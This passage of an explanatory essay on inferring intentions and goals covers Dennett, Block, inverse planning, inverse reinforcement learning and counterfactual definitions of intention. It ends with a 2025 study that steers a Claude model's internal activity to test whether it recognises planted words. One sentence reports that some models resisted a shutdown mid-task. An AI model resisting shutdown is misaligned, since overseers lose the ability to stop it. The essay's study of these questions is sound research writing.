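Dennett argues that calling the picture "F" and sending only the letter wouldn't really shorten the description, because a system of names would need a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, and the names would then be as long as the dot-by-dot lists. Similarly, inventing a separate desire for each thing that happens to the lectern doesn't make its behaviour more orderly.

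Often we don't need an exact description. Someone who bets on the colour of the next dot can follow the simple rule, lose some of the time, and still make money. Dennett remarks that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns of astrology, only by selling them to others. Like the bettor, we accept some wrong predictions when we take the intentional stance, because the right ones take so little effort. If someone throws a brick at a man's head, we don't have to trace the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from his eye to his muscles to predict that he will duck.

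Dennett's best example is the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway and played out on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off or stays off. These rules are the entire physics of this world. But small patterns of cells can travel across the grid, and enough of them could in principle form a computer that plays chess against itself. By one estimate, that computer would take up about ten trillion cells and fill a screen some three kilometres across.

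Anyone could predict this structure's behaviour by applying the rule to each cell, but it would take trillions of steps. Someone who knew which groups of cells stood for which chess moves could predict its next move by asking what White ought to do. She would sometimes be wrong, because the program might play badly or stray cells might drift in and break the structure. For Dennett, a pattern that saves this much effort is as real as anything else we talk about at that level.

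### Does the desire cause the move?

In the Game of Life, a cell turns on because of its eight neighbours. White's wish to avoid checkmate is not an additional force on the cells. A successful prediction therefore doesn't necessarily show that a desire caused anything, since a barometer also predicts storms without causing them.

Davidson's examples of Larry and the climber show that we can predict an act correctly without knowing what caused it. We would predict Larry's visit to the barber from either of his two wishes. We might also predict that the climber will let go, and be right even if his hand only goes slack from fright. Watching each man in other circumstances would help us identify the cause. But Dennett's requirement that the intentional stance predict many of a system's actions is a test of the system as a whole, so a person who easily passes it may still lose his grip from fright.

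Dennett separates two claims. The first is that the intentional stance picks out a real pattern in what people do, which he regards as beyond doubt. The second is that a matching pattern in the brain, with a distinct state for each belief and desire, produces this behaviour. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defended the second claim, arguing that we think in an inner language whose sentences are physical structures in the brain. If so, the wish for a haircut could be one such structure and could cause a trip to the barber. In 1981, Dennett expected some version of this theory to prove correct, because a finite brain copes with endless new situations and human language is our only model of a system that can represent so much. But he insisted that the theory was a hypothesis about brains and that our success in predicting one another could not establish it.

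Ten years later, Dennett gave more weight to an alternative he shared with Paul Churchland. On this view, the processes behind our behaviour are spread through the brain and only look like separate, sharply defined beliefs once we put them into words. Behaviour can follow principles that aren't represented in the brain, just as a bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics without containing a representation of them.

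In an example Dennett gave in 1978, the designer of a chess program remarks that a rival program thinks it should get its queen out early. This is useful to know before playing against it. Yet the program contains no instruction like "get the queen out early". The habit results from many features working together, so a programmer who wanted to remove the supposed belief would not know which line to delete.

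In the simple program described above, by contrast, the score of −1,000 is something very like the desire to avoid checkmate. If a programmer changed it to 0 and left everything else alone, the computer would take the knight, provided that no other reply left it worse off. This change would alter the desire, or at least the state that plays its role, and so show that the state affects the move. Using the intentional stance, we could predict the same pawn move without opening the program, but we could not tell whether the program contained such a score.

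### Centres of gravity

Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A light rod one metre long, with a 1-kilogram weight at one end and a 3-kilogram weight at the other, has its centre of gravity 25 centimetres from the heavier end. If that end sticks out over the edge of a table by less than 25 centimetres, the rod stays put, and if it sticks out any further, the rod tips over. We can predict this from a single point, although nothing marks the point on the rod and no microscope could find it.

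Critics objected to Dennett's comparison of beliefs to centres of gravity for opposite reasons. The philosopher Peter Smith thought that centres of gravity were useful fictions, and that Dennett surely wanted beliefs to be more than that. Fred Dretske thought that centres of gravity were perfectly real. Dennett takes an intermediate position: centres of gravity are abstract, but they deserve their place in science because they represent real forces so economically. He contrasts them with his "lost sock centre", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

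Does the centre of gravity make the rod tip over? The earth pulls on the two weights, not separately on the point between them, but whether the rod tips does depend on where that point is. If we swap the weights, the centre moves back over the table and the rod stays where it is. We can't move the centre without moving some of the matter that determines it, so swapping the weights isn't quite like pushing down the mercury in a barometer. The same problem arises with a desire if it is a pattern in the whole system, because we can change it only by changing the parts.

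Some readers concluded that, on Dennett's account, beliefs cause nothing. He rejects this in a note to *Real Patterns*, writing that anyone who has found a predictive pattern of this kind has thereby found "a causal power", meaning something that changes a later outcome when we vary it. That inference seems too quick, since a barometer's reading predicts the weather, but changing the reading does not change the weather. Still, his test of varying something to see what changes is the right one, and it is close to Woodward's.

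### Replies from a table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argues that two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation while only one of them was intelligent. He accepts that a thinking machine could work differently from us. If we met Martians who traded with us, wrote for our journals and made films we enjoyed, it would be chauvinism to call them stupid because their psychology differed from ours. But he thinks some ways of producing the right behaviour would involve no intelligence.

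Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program to imitate a psychiatrist. It searches for key words, and replies to any sentence about the user's father with a remark such as "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The program is an easy case for Dennett, because anyone who attributes an interest in fathers to it will soon make bad predictions.

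Block's own example is a machine whose programmers have listed every possible conversation of, say, an hour in which one side talks sensibly. After each user message, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins the same way as the current one and prints the next line. It could talk about its holiday plans as convincingly as anyone, but Block thinks it would have the intelligence of a toaster.

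Christopher Peacocke, who devised the patient with the helpful neurophysiologist, published a similar case about a whole body in 1983. A computer on Mars controls a human-looking body by radio. The computer stores an enormous but finite list of how a typical human would respond to each stimulus after each possible history. The body goes to the barber at the right times and complains about the result, but it seems wrong to say that it wants a haircut.

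Dennett's remarks on the growth of complexity suggest a reply. Suppose there are only 20 sensible things for the user to say at each of 30 turns. The table then has to cover 20³⁰, or about 10³⁹, different conversations, which is over a hundred billion times the number of atoms in a human body, so no such table could exist. Any real machine that talked this well would have to produce its replies by combining a far smaller set of states in new ways. So although Dennett's definition refers only to prediction, he says that it puts "a severe constraint on the internal constitution" of anything that meets it.

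This is a good reason to think that people whose behaviour is predictable in many cases have internal states that function much as beliefs and desires do. It doesn't answer Block's point about what belief is, because that point requires only that his machine be possible. If having beliefs is just being predictable in the right way, Block's lookup table has beliefs. Dennett can accept this or add a condition about what happens inside the system.

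Changing the table also shows how the machine differs from a person, which conversation doesn't. If a technician changes one entry so that the machine answers "Lyon" when a user opens by asking for the capital of France, its replies in every other conversation will still fit Paris being the capital. A woman who comes to believe that Lyon is the capital will change dozens of other answers too, and perhaps her plans to visit the French parliament. In the table, a separate entry produces each reply, and no single state produces them all. We can predict what the machine will print by attributing to it the belief that Paris is the capital, but it contains nothing we could alter to change that belief.

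Peacocke's body also has a radio link, which probably matters less than the list. In 1978 Dennett wrote a story in which surgeons keep his brain in a vat and connect it to his body by radio, and most readers readily accept that he still wants things. If the computer on Mars worked as flexibly as a brain, we could say that the desires belonged to the body and the computer together.

### The soprano and the free lunch

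Even if there is a distinct inner state for each desire, what the desire is for may not affect what the person does. Dretske, in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, pointed out that when a soprano's high notes shatter a glass, the glass would break just the same if her words meant something else or nothing. Perhaps a brain state likewise moves an arm because of its electrical properties, and not because it is a wish for a haircut. Sayre-McCord had this worry about Davidson.

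If the soprano sings different words to the same notes, the glass still breaks, but if she sings the same words an octave lower, it doesn't. Dennett's note describes a case in which meaning matters more than physical form. A restaurant's "Free Lunch" sign draws a bigger crowd in New York than it would in Tokyo, where fewer passers-by can read it. Changing the sign's colour or lettering affects the crowd much less than changing its meaning. A Japanese translation would look completely different but would presumably draw a crowd in Tokyo too.

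A critic can object that this only moves the problem into the heads of the passers-by, because light from the sign affects their eyes, their nerves pass on electrical signals, and no nerve responds to the meaning of a word. Dretske, who wanted to show that meaning does matter, argued that when an animal learns, an inner state may come to control a movement because of what that state indicates. If a rat learns to press a bar when it hears a tone, the state that the tone produces now moves its paw because that state indicated the tone during training. On this account, meaning helps explain how the mechanism developed, but it adds no further force at the moment of action.

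Dennett doesn't think an extra push is needed. A thousand hungry New Yorkers have different brains, and their nerves fire in different ways as they cross the road, but they all believe there is a free lunch and want one. If we changed the nerve signals but kept the belief and the desire, they would still cross. If we convinced them that the sign was a joke, most of them wouldn't. We can reject this as an account of causes only if we require a cause to produce its effect, as Malebranche did, and not just make a difference to it. When we ask whether someone crossed the road because of the lunch, we usually want to know whether it made a difference. But the climber's wish made a difference too, so making a difference isn't enough to show that he acted on it.

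### Two accounts of Ella

Suppose two attributions of beliefs and desires predict a person equally well. Davidson thought the difference between them would be as harmless as the difference between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which describe the same facts. Dennett thinks the two accounts could really disagree. He imagines two men, Brown and Jones, who interpret a woman called Ella differently and bet on what she will do.

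Suppose Brown and Jones make 1,000 predictions each. Both are right about 900 and both are wrong about 20. Of the other 80, only Brown is right about 40 and only Jones is right about 40. Each is therefore right 940 times, and neither can find anything in his errors that would help him improve. Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself, Jones predicts that she won't, and she does. In Dennett's view, this doesn't show that Brown understood her and Jones didn't. Jones can count it as one of his expected errors, just as Brown did when he predicted that Ella would order the steak and she ordered the lobster.

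Dennett concedes that in the last seconds the evidence would come to favour Brown, and that someone who had studied Ella's brain closely enough might have predicted this. But that person would have given up the intentional stance for the physical or design stance. He thinks both men could have found a real pattern within the intentional stance, and that no deeper fact would show that one of them had described her real beliefs.

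This is hard to accept in Ella's case, because a woman who kills herself deliberately presumably intended to, whatever Jones's score was on other days. Jones could admit that Ella intended it at the end and still deny that she had been planning it for weeks. Dennett's view is easier to believe about the weeks before her death than about her last few seconds.

Dennett also thinks such ties are rare, and in 1981 he called the possibility of radically different but equally good interpretations "practically negligible" for human beings. He credited the point to the computer scientist John McCarthy, whose *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1976) discusses beliefs and wants in machines. The longer a coded message is, the less likely it is that two unrelated ways of decoding it will both make sense. A single trip to the barber is like a very short message, and we can read it as a trip for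 a haircut or for a soda. Watching Larry for a few months would probably rule out one reading as a general account of why he goes. If it didn't, Davidson would still hold that one of the two desires may have caused any given trip, while Dennett would allow that there may be nothing left to discover.

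## A student choosing between food trucks: computing goals from behaviour

Watching Larry for a few months would probably show whether he goes to the barber for haircuts or for cream soda, but Dennett gave no rule for how much each visit should change an observer's mind. Psychologists and computer scientists have since proposed such rules. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) tested one with the example of a student looking for lunch.

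Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit the student's campus, which has only two spots where they can park. When he leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, where he finds the Lebanese truck. Then he turns back and goes to the Korean truck.

Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food, thought the Mexican truck was probably round the corner, and likes Korean food better than Lebanese. The Mexican truck isn't there, so a rule such as "people want whatever they walk towards" couldn't lead to this conclusion.

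In the experiment, 16 people watched short animations in which a triangle represented the student. They rated from 1 to 7 how much it liked each truck, and how strongly it had believed at the start that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing. Baker and colleagues varied the positions of the trucks and walls, the starting point and the path to make 78 scenarios. They dropped five in which the triangle's movements made no sense for a rational agent, and compared people's ratings of the other 73 with a computer model's predictions.

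### From the path to the goal

The model uses Bayes' rule. The probability of a goal given the path is proportional to the goal's prior probability (its probability before anyone saw the path) times the probability of the path given the goal.

Suppose the student wants either Korean or Mexican food, and the two are equally likely beforehand. Someone who wants Korean food will rarely walk past the Korean truck and around the building, so we give that path a probability of 0.1. We give it 0.8 for someone who wants Mexican food.

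| Goal | Prior | Probability of the path given the goal | Product | Probability of the goal given the path |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korean food | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05/0.45 = 0.11 |
| Mexican food | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40/0.45 = 0.89 |

The prior matters too. If only one student in ten prefers Mexican food, the products are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. The probability that he wants Mexican food is then 0.08 / (0.09 + 0.08) ≈ 0.47, even though he walked straight past the alternative.

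To get figures like 0.1 and 0.8, the model computes what someone with each goal would do. Each truck has a value for the student, and each step subtracts a small amount. He sees only what is in his line of sight and updates his beliefs accordingly. He usually takes the best action. The probability of an action is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its expected value, where β measures how reliably he chooses well. The β that best fitted people's ratings was 2.5. At that value, he picks the better of two actions 92% of the time if it is better by one unit, and 56% if it is better by a tenth of a unit. *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2009) had already described this kind of inference, which uses a model of planning to infer goals from actions.

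The 2017 model also had to infer beliefs and desires together. Suppose a Korean lunch is worth 6 to the student and a Mexican one 10, and that walking round the building takes 2 off the value of lunch, as does walking back. If he stops at the Korean truck, he gets 6. If he goes round, he gets 10 − 2 = 8 if the Mexican truck is there and 6 − 4 = 2 if it isn't. When he thinks the truck is there with probability *p*, going round is worth 2 + 6*p* on average, which beats 6 only if *p* is above two-thirds. But if a Mexican lunch is worth 20, going round is worth 2 + 16*p*, and he should go if *p* is above a quarter. So an observer can't tell from the walk alone whether he mildly prefers Mexican food and is fairly sure of finding it, or loves it and is only hopeful.

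### How well did the model match people?

Baker and colleagues compared the full model with three simpler ones. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average ratings over the 73 scenarios, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
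| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Simple cues from the movement, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Averaging within each of seven scenario types raised the full model's correlations to 0.97 for desires and 0.91 for beliefs.

These figures are high, but a simpler model based on cues, with ten weights fitted to people's answers, did about as well as the full model on beliefs. The 0.91 for desires also slightly overstates the full model's accuracy. The 73 scenarios fell into seven types, and people gave nearly the same desire ratings to all scenarios of one type. The model predicted the differences between types well, but within a type its predictions for single scenarios had almost no relation to people's ratings (a partial correlation of 0.07).

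A second experiment, with 176 people, is more convincing because nobody had designed the model for it. This time the participants couldn't see where the food was. They knew that the student liked the Afghan cart best, then the Burmese, then the Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. One cart stood to the north, one to the west and one to the east. The student looked north, went on to look west, then came back and ate at the north cart, and the participants had to work out which cart was where.

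The north cart can't be the Afghan one, because if it had been open he would have stayed, and if it had been closed he couldn't have eaten there. It can't be the Colombian one either, because he would have looked east before settling for his last choice, so it must be the Burmese one. If the west cart had been Colombian, he would have gone east to try the Afghan one, so the Afghan cart is in the west and closed. Participants overwhelmingly chose this arrangement, which was also the model's answer. Over all 19 scenarios, the full model's correlation with people's answers was 0.91, compared with 0.61 for the simple cues, even though the cues had 48 fitted weights.

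The model predicts what people will infer, but it can't show that their inferences are correct, because an animated triangle has no real food preferences. Baker and colleagues suggest that people and the model may both be right about someone walking to lunch, because this is an old and simple problem that humans probably solve efficiently. They add that people may also assume rationality in situations where others don't plan well.

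### What the assumption of rationality contributes

In the lunch example, the path is evidence of the student's goal only because its probability differs between the two goals, 0.1 for one and 0.8 for the other. Those figures assume that he pursues his goal sensibly. If he wandered at random, the path would be equally probable whatever he wanted, and the probability that he wanted Mexican food would stay at 0.5. If he tended to walk away from the food he wanted, the two figures might be swapped, and the same path would make Korean food the more likely goal, with a probability of 0.89.

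Computer scientists met this problem in a more general form. In reinforcement learning, a reward function assigns a number to each situation or action, and a program learns to act in ways that collect as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward function from the behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), found that many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal.

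The simplest of them gives a reward of zero for everything. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that every way of behaving is optimal for this function, so it is always a possible answer. If the student gets nothing from any lunch and loses nothing by walking, then walking round the building, going straight to the Korean truck and standing still all score 0. An observer who looks only for a goal that would make the student's behaviour optimal can't rule out that the student had no goal.

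Ng and Russell dealt with this by preferring the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but they call it a heuristic, and it could be wrong about a student who doesn't care much where he eats.

### Swapping the trucks

We can also rule out the zero reward by assuming that the student makes mistakes in the way Baker's model describes. With nothing to gain, he would then choose at random, so if he goes one way on 80% of days, he must be gaining something from it, though it may still be unclear what.

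Suppose the student can leave his building through a garden, which leads to the Mexican truck, or onto a street, which leads to the Korean one. He goes through the garden on 80% of days, which is odds of 4 to 1. With β set at 1, the garden route must be worth ln 4 (about 1.39) more to him than the street route. That difference may come from a preference for Mexican food or for walking through the garden.

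Now swap the trucks, so that the garden leads to the Korean one. If *g* is what the garden adds for him and *m* is what Mexican food adds, we knew before the swap that *g* + *m* = 1.39. His behaviour afterwards tells us *g* − *m*:

| Days on which he takes the garden after the swap | Value of the garden | Value of Mexican over Korean food |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
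| 20% | 0 | 1.39 |

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that behaviour in a single environment can't separate what an agent gets from an action now from what it expects to get later as a result. If there are 10 places and 4 directions to move in from each, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. Behaviour gives us only 30, because the probabilities of the four directions at each place must add up to 1, and this leaves 10 undetermined. But if we also see the same agent in a second environment that is different enough, or another agent with the same rewards but a different level of patience, we can work out all the rewards except for a constant added to all of them. We don't need to know that constant, because adding 5, say, to every reward doesn't change what the agent does.

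*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends such results to more kinds of reward function, more ways of planning, and tasks with any element of chance. Often we need to distinguish between the remaining candidate goals only if they would lead to different behaviour in the situation we care about. If we only want to predict where the student will have lunch tomorrow, with the trucks in their usual places, we don't need to know whether he likes burritos or gardens.

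### When we don't know how someone pursues his goals

Cao and colleagues assume that the agent's mistakes are random and of a known kind. People also make systematic mistakes, so Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and lapses. An observer has to infer both from behaviour alone.

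It turns out that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof is very short: let the planner produce that behaviour whatever the rewards are. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe some less trivial combinations. Applied to the student, three possibilities are:

- He has no preferences, and his planner sends him round the building and back regardless.
- He gets a reward for each step he in fact takes and for no other, and his planner always picks the step with the highest reward.
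- He is penalised for each step he in fact takes and for no other, and his planner always picks the worst step available.

These explanations are silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations favours them rather than ruling them out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the rewards. Any correct combination of the two lets us compute the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The silly combinations are hardly more complex than the behaviour, because they consist of it plus a line or two of code.

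A sensible account of a real person is probably longer. In one study, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for things, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's wants and lapses would have to include the size of every such effect. Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of their argument a conjecture, and they admit that what counts as simple depends on the programming language.

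Their second argument does not depend on any claim about how complicated people are. If we reverse both halves of the correct account of the student, he hates Mexican food and always acts against his own preferences. This takes only a couple of minus signs, so the reversed account is about as simple as the correct one, and it makes the same predictions in every environment. Swapping the trucks would not show which account is correct, because a man who prefers Mexican food and acts sensibly and a man who hates it and always does what he least wants would both follow the Mexican truck to its new place.

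One can reply that the reversed account misuses the word "want". As we have defined it, an intention guides a person towards doing what they intend, so a state that always leads the student to burritos isn't an aversion to them. This seems right, but it rests on what we mean by wanting rather than on anything we saw him do, which makes it what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. They conclude that we need some assumptions of this kind, and they hope that a few will be enough.

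The reply also doesn't help with more ordinary cases, such as the woman who wants clean teeth but keeps putting off the dentist. Perhaps clean teeth are worth 10 to her and the unpleasantness of a visit counts for 12, so she is right to stay at home. Or perhaps clean teeth are worth 30, but she gives future benefits only a third of their proper weight, so they count for 10 when she decides and she still stays at home. If a dentist offered instant results, she would go in the second case but not in the first, though we can conclude this only if we assume that impatience is her one weakness. Armstrong and Mindermann mention work by Owain Evans and colleagues that infers people's preferences together with particular biases. That work relies on the researchers having chosen the right biases to include.

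People nevertheless judge one another's wants and lapses constantly, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions they didn't learn by observation. But people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and the order in which questions are asked can change what someone says about their own values.

### Alice's poker hand

An observer who can look inside the agent is in a better position. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only one possible hand can beat, but Bob has been betting very confidently. She calls, so they show their cards and the better hand takes the money.

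Alice's call fits two opposite goals. She may want to win the money, and call because her cards are very strong. Or she may be in love with Bob and want him to win, and call because his confidence has convinced her that he has the one hand that beats hers.

Suppose Alice is a program. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Anyone who can read the code can tell which version is playing, just as a programmer can find the penalty for checkmate in a simple chess program. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if a quantity labelled "chance of winning" in the code really is an estimate of that chance. A human brain has no such labels.

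We could also watch Alice play when she knows what Bob has. If she folds a losing hand, she is probably after the money. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice with a human, but point out that we would again be assuming she is reasonably sensible.

### Is there a goal at all?

So far we have assumed that the student has a goal. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's question about thermostats into a calculation. They call a system a "device" when we describe it by how it responds to its inputs, and an "agent" when we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. They give each description a prior probability of one half and use Bayes' rule to see which explains the behaviour better.

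The test case is a triangle on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Modelled as a device, the triangle follows a rule that sets its next move based only on its last move and what is directly in front of it. About 280 trillion such rules are possible. Modelled as an agent, it tries to reach one of the balloons by the shortest route but sometimes makes a mistake.

When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the path had a probability of about 1 in 82,000 if it was an agent and 1 in 77 million if it was a device. The odds are therefore about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. Neither figure is large, because there are a great many paths it could have taken, but only the ratio matters. We can work out the odds for the other paths from the results in the same way:

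| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Heads for the magenta balloon, then for the green one | Agent | Over 100 trillion to 1 |
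| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is better evidence of a goal than the perfect trip to the magenta one. It was longer, so there was more behaviour to explain, and the blue balloon was hard to reach by accident.

The triangle that seemed to change goals counts as an agent only if we allow agents to do so. When Orseau and colleagues assumed a single goal throughout, the device description was better, by odds of about a trillion to one. So the result depends heavily on which kinds of agent the observer considers. If the triangle had been heading for an unmarked corner of the grid, none of the four goals would have explained its path. The method also had to classify the random path as either an agent's or a device's, although neither description fits it well.

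The choice of devices also matters. If we allow any computer program to count as a device, some of those programs will work out the best route to a balloon. Describing an agent as a device then makes the description longer only by a fixed amount, the length of the planning code. Orseau and colleagues suggest limiting this by making slow programs less probable.

Their test finds the shorter description, which doesn't always describe what goes on inside. They give the example of a neural network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program. The network plays well without searching ahead, by responding to the position on the board, so mechanically it is a device. But a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at go" takes one line. Dennett would be content with this result, but Block would object that his enormous table of conversations would also pass the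 test.

### Would he have gone anyway?

Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a different test in 2022. Roughly, a system is an agent if it would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A stone would fall the same way whatever effects its fall had. The student would take the other door if the trucks changed places, provided he cares about the trucks and knows they have moved.

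In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner apply a similar idea to particular outcomes. Roughly, a person intends an outcome of an action if he would not have taken the action had it made no difference to whether the outcome occurred. Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues developed a related definition in 2024, based on whether the agent would have been happy to do something else if that had also guaranteed the outcome.

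Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one man. We can apply their rough definition by counting each death as −1. Pulling the lever gives −1 and leaving it gives −5, so the person at the lever pulls it. If the man on the side track were going to die anyway, pulling would give −1 and leaving it would give −6. If he were going to survive anyway, pulling would give 0 and leaving it would give −5. Pulling is better either way, so the person at the lever didn't intend the man's death. But if the five were going to survive anyway, the person would have left the lever alone, and so did intend to save them.

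In another version, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley will stop only if it hits the man. If pulling the lever didn't affect whether the trolley hit him, it wouldn't affect the five either, and there would be no reason to pull it. So on this definition, the person at the lever intends the trolley to hit the man. People typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in this version. The definition also agrees with the usual verdict that the man who goes on pumping poisoned water doesn't intend the harm, since he would have pumped it whether or not it harmed anyone.

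Suppose one student wants Mexican food and thinks the Mexican truck is probably behind the building. Another wants Korean food but likes to take a walk before lunch. On a day when the Lebanese truck is behind the building, both students walk past the Korean truck, go round the building and come back.

| Situation | Student who wants Mexican food | Student who wants a walk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As it was | Goes round | Goes round |
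| A friend is bringing him a Mexican lunch anyway | Doesn't go round | Goes round |
| He knows the Mexican truck is off the road | Doesn't go round | Goes round |

Both students walked round the building, but only the first did so to get Mexican food. The path alone doesn't distinguish them, though a model like Baker's would assign a higher probability to the first student's motive if people rarely go for a walk before lunch.

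The second and third rows describe things that didn't happen, so a passive observer has to infer them. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume that the agent maximises expected utility and calculate what he would have done. But this calculation requires knowing how much he values each outcome, which we couldn't infer from his behaviour. An observer who already believes that the student loves burritos will calculate that he would have stayed away, while one who believes that he loves walking will calculate that he would have gone.

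An experimenter could instead create the missing situations by tossing a coin each morning and, on heads, sending the student a true message that the Mexican truck isn't coming. If he goes straight to the Korean truck on days he gets the message, but goes round the building on other days, his walks round the building depend on the prospect of Mexican food.

The experimenter has to change the student's beliefs as well as the truck's location. The Mexican truck wasn't on campus that day, so the student's walk couldn't have got him a Mexican lunch, but he went because he thought it might. For this reason, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention relative to the agent's own probabilities and preferences.

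The message must also have no other effect on him. It might remind him that he is short of time, or make him stop to reply just as he reaches the Korean truck. Sending him an equally long message about something else on the other days would help, just as the people who planned their lunch were a good comparison for those who planned when to write a CV.

Even a well-run experiment could mislead us if the student wants both the food and the walk, and either desire would be enough to get him round the building. As with Jones's decision and fear in Frankfurt's example, we would have to remove one motive before testing the other, perhaps by waiting for a day when the student has just come back from a run. The experiment also wouldn't rule out a deviant route like the climber's, since the message might also stop a student who wanders round the building by accident because thoughts of burritos have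 distracted him.

The student may also have the more immediate aim of finding out what is parked in the far spot. Baker and colleagues suggest a way to test for this, although they don't present it as one. Suppose the building has a window that lets him see the far spot but not reach it. If the window is closer than the corner, their model predicts that he will sometimes go there first, which someone out for a walk would have no reason to do.

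These experiments take many lunch hours, and they show what the student generally does, not why he chose a truck on one particular Tuesday. Investigators may be better able to explain a single act by a program, if they can rerun it from the same starting point with one thing changed. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes numerical measures of agency and intention for autonomous systems that have caused harm, and adds counterfactual versions of the events to the record of what happened.

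## Language models: a planted word and an ignored shutdown instruction

Researchers can rerun a language model in this way. The model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token, a word or part of a word. Researchers can restart a conversation at any point, change the text or the model's internal activity, and see what the model writes next. In 2025 they used this method to study whether a model can tell its own words from words somebody put into its answer, and why some models resisted a shutdown in the middle of a task.

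### A word the model didn't choose

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested several of Anthropic's Claude models. The experimenters gave a model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asked which word came to mind. Instead of letting it answer, they filled in an unrelated word, such as "bread", as though the model had written it. Then they asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" The model usually replied, correctly, that it was an accident.

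The model might have reached this answer by going back to the sentence and inferring that "bread" was an unlikely response, as any reader could. Or it might have compared "bread" with a prediction it had formed before the word appeared. To find out which, Lindsey changed the model's internal activity before the planted word without changing the text.

This activity is a series of long lists of numbers, which the model calculates layer by layer. To find a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activity when the model was about to respond to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for 100 other words. If a list had only three numbers, say 5, 2 and 7 for bread and 4, 2 and 3 on average, the pattern would be 1, 0 and 4. To insert it at double strength, the experimenters would add 2, 0 and 8 to the activity while the model processed the sentence about the painting.

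With the bread pattern in place, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned "bread" less often and sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentences and words, and compared the matching pattern with no pattern and with the pattern for some other word. The model disowned the planted word least often with the matching pattern. The experimenters found no similar effect when they inserted the pattern only after the planted word, while the model was processing their question.

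Lindsey concludes that the model uses its earlier activity to decide whether it meant the word. Alternatively, the pattern may have changed how the model interpreted the sentence about the painting, so that "bread" seemed a sensible response when the model checked. Lindsey tested whether the model could still copy the sentence, to make sure that the pattern hadn't overwritten it. But a model might copy a sentence perfectly and still treat it as related to bread. Lindsey allows for possibilities in between, since a model could use any stage of its earlier processing.

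The size of the effect depended on the layer and on the strength of the pattern. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 showed the largest reductions in how often they disowned the word, and many other models showed smaller ones. The comparison uses each model's best combination of layer and strength, which overstates the effect for all of them. Suppose a model disowns the word 90% of the time, whatever the experimenters insert. If they try 100 combinations with 50 trials each, the best one will probably show a reduction of about 10 percentage points by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for Opus 4.1's result, because the effect was concentrated in a range of layers slightly past the middle.

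### Comparison with I Spy

The design resembles the I Spy experiment, in which students partly took credit for stops that a confederate had forced. In both, somebody else produced the act and the experimenters supplied a thought that matched it, so neither experiment shows whether intentions produce acts. The thought had to come before the act to have its effect, as Wegner and Wheatley's principle of priority requires. The planted word also tested consistency, and the pattern for a different word did not work as well.

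The two experiments differ in how they produced the thought. A student who heard "swan" might start looking for the swan, and might therefore feel that she had meant to stop there. Lindsey changed the model's state directly and kept its input text the same in every condition, which is closer to what Desmurget's surgeons did with an electrode.

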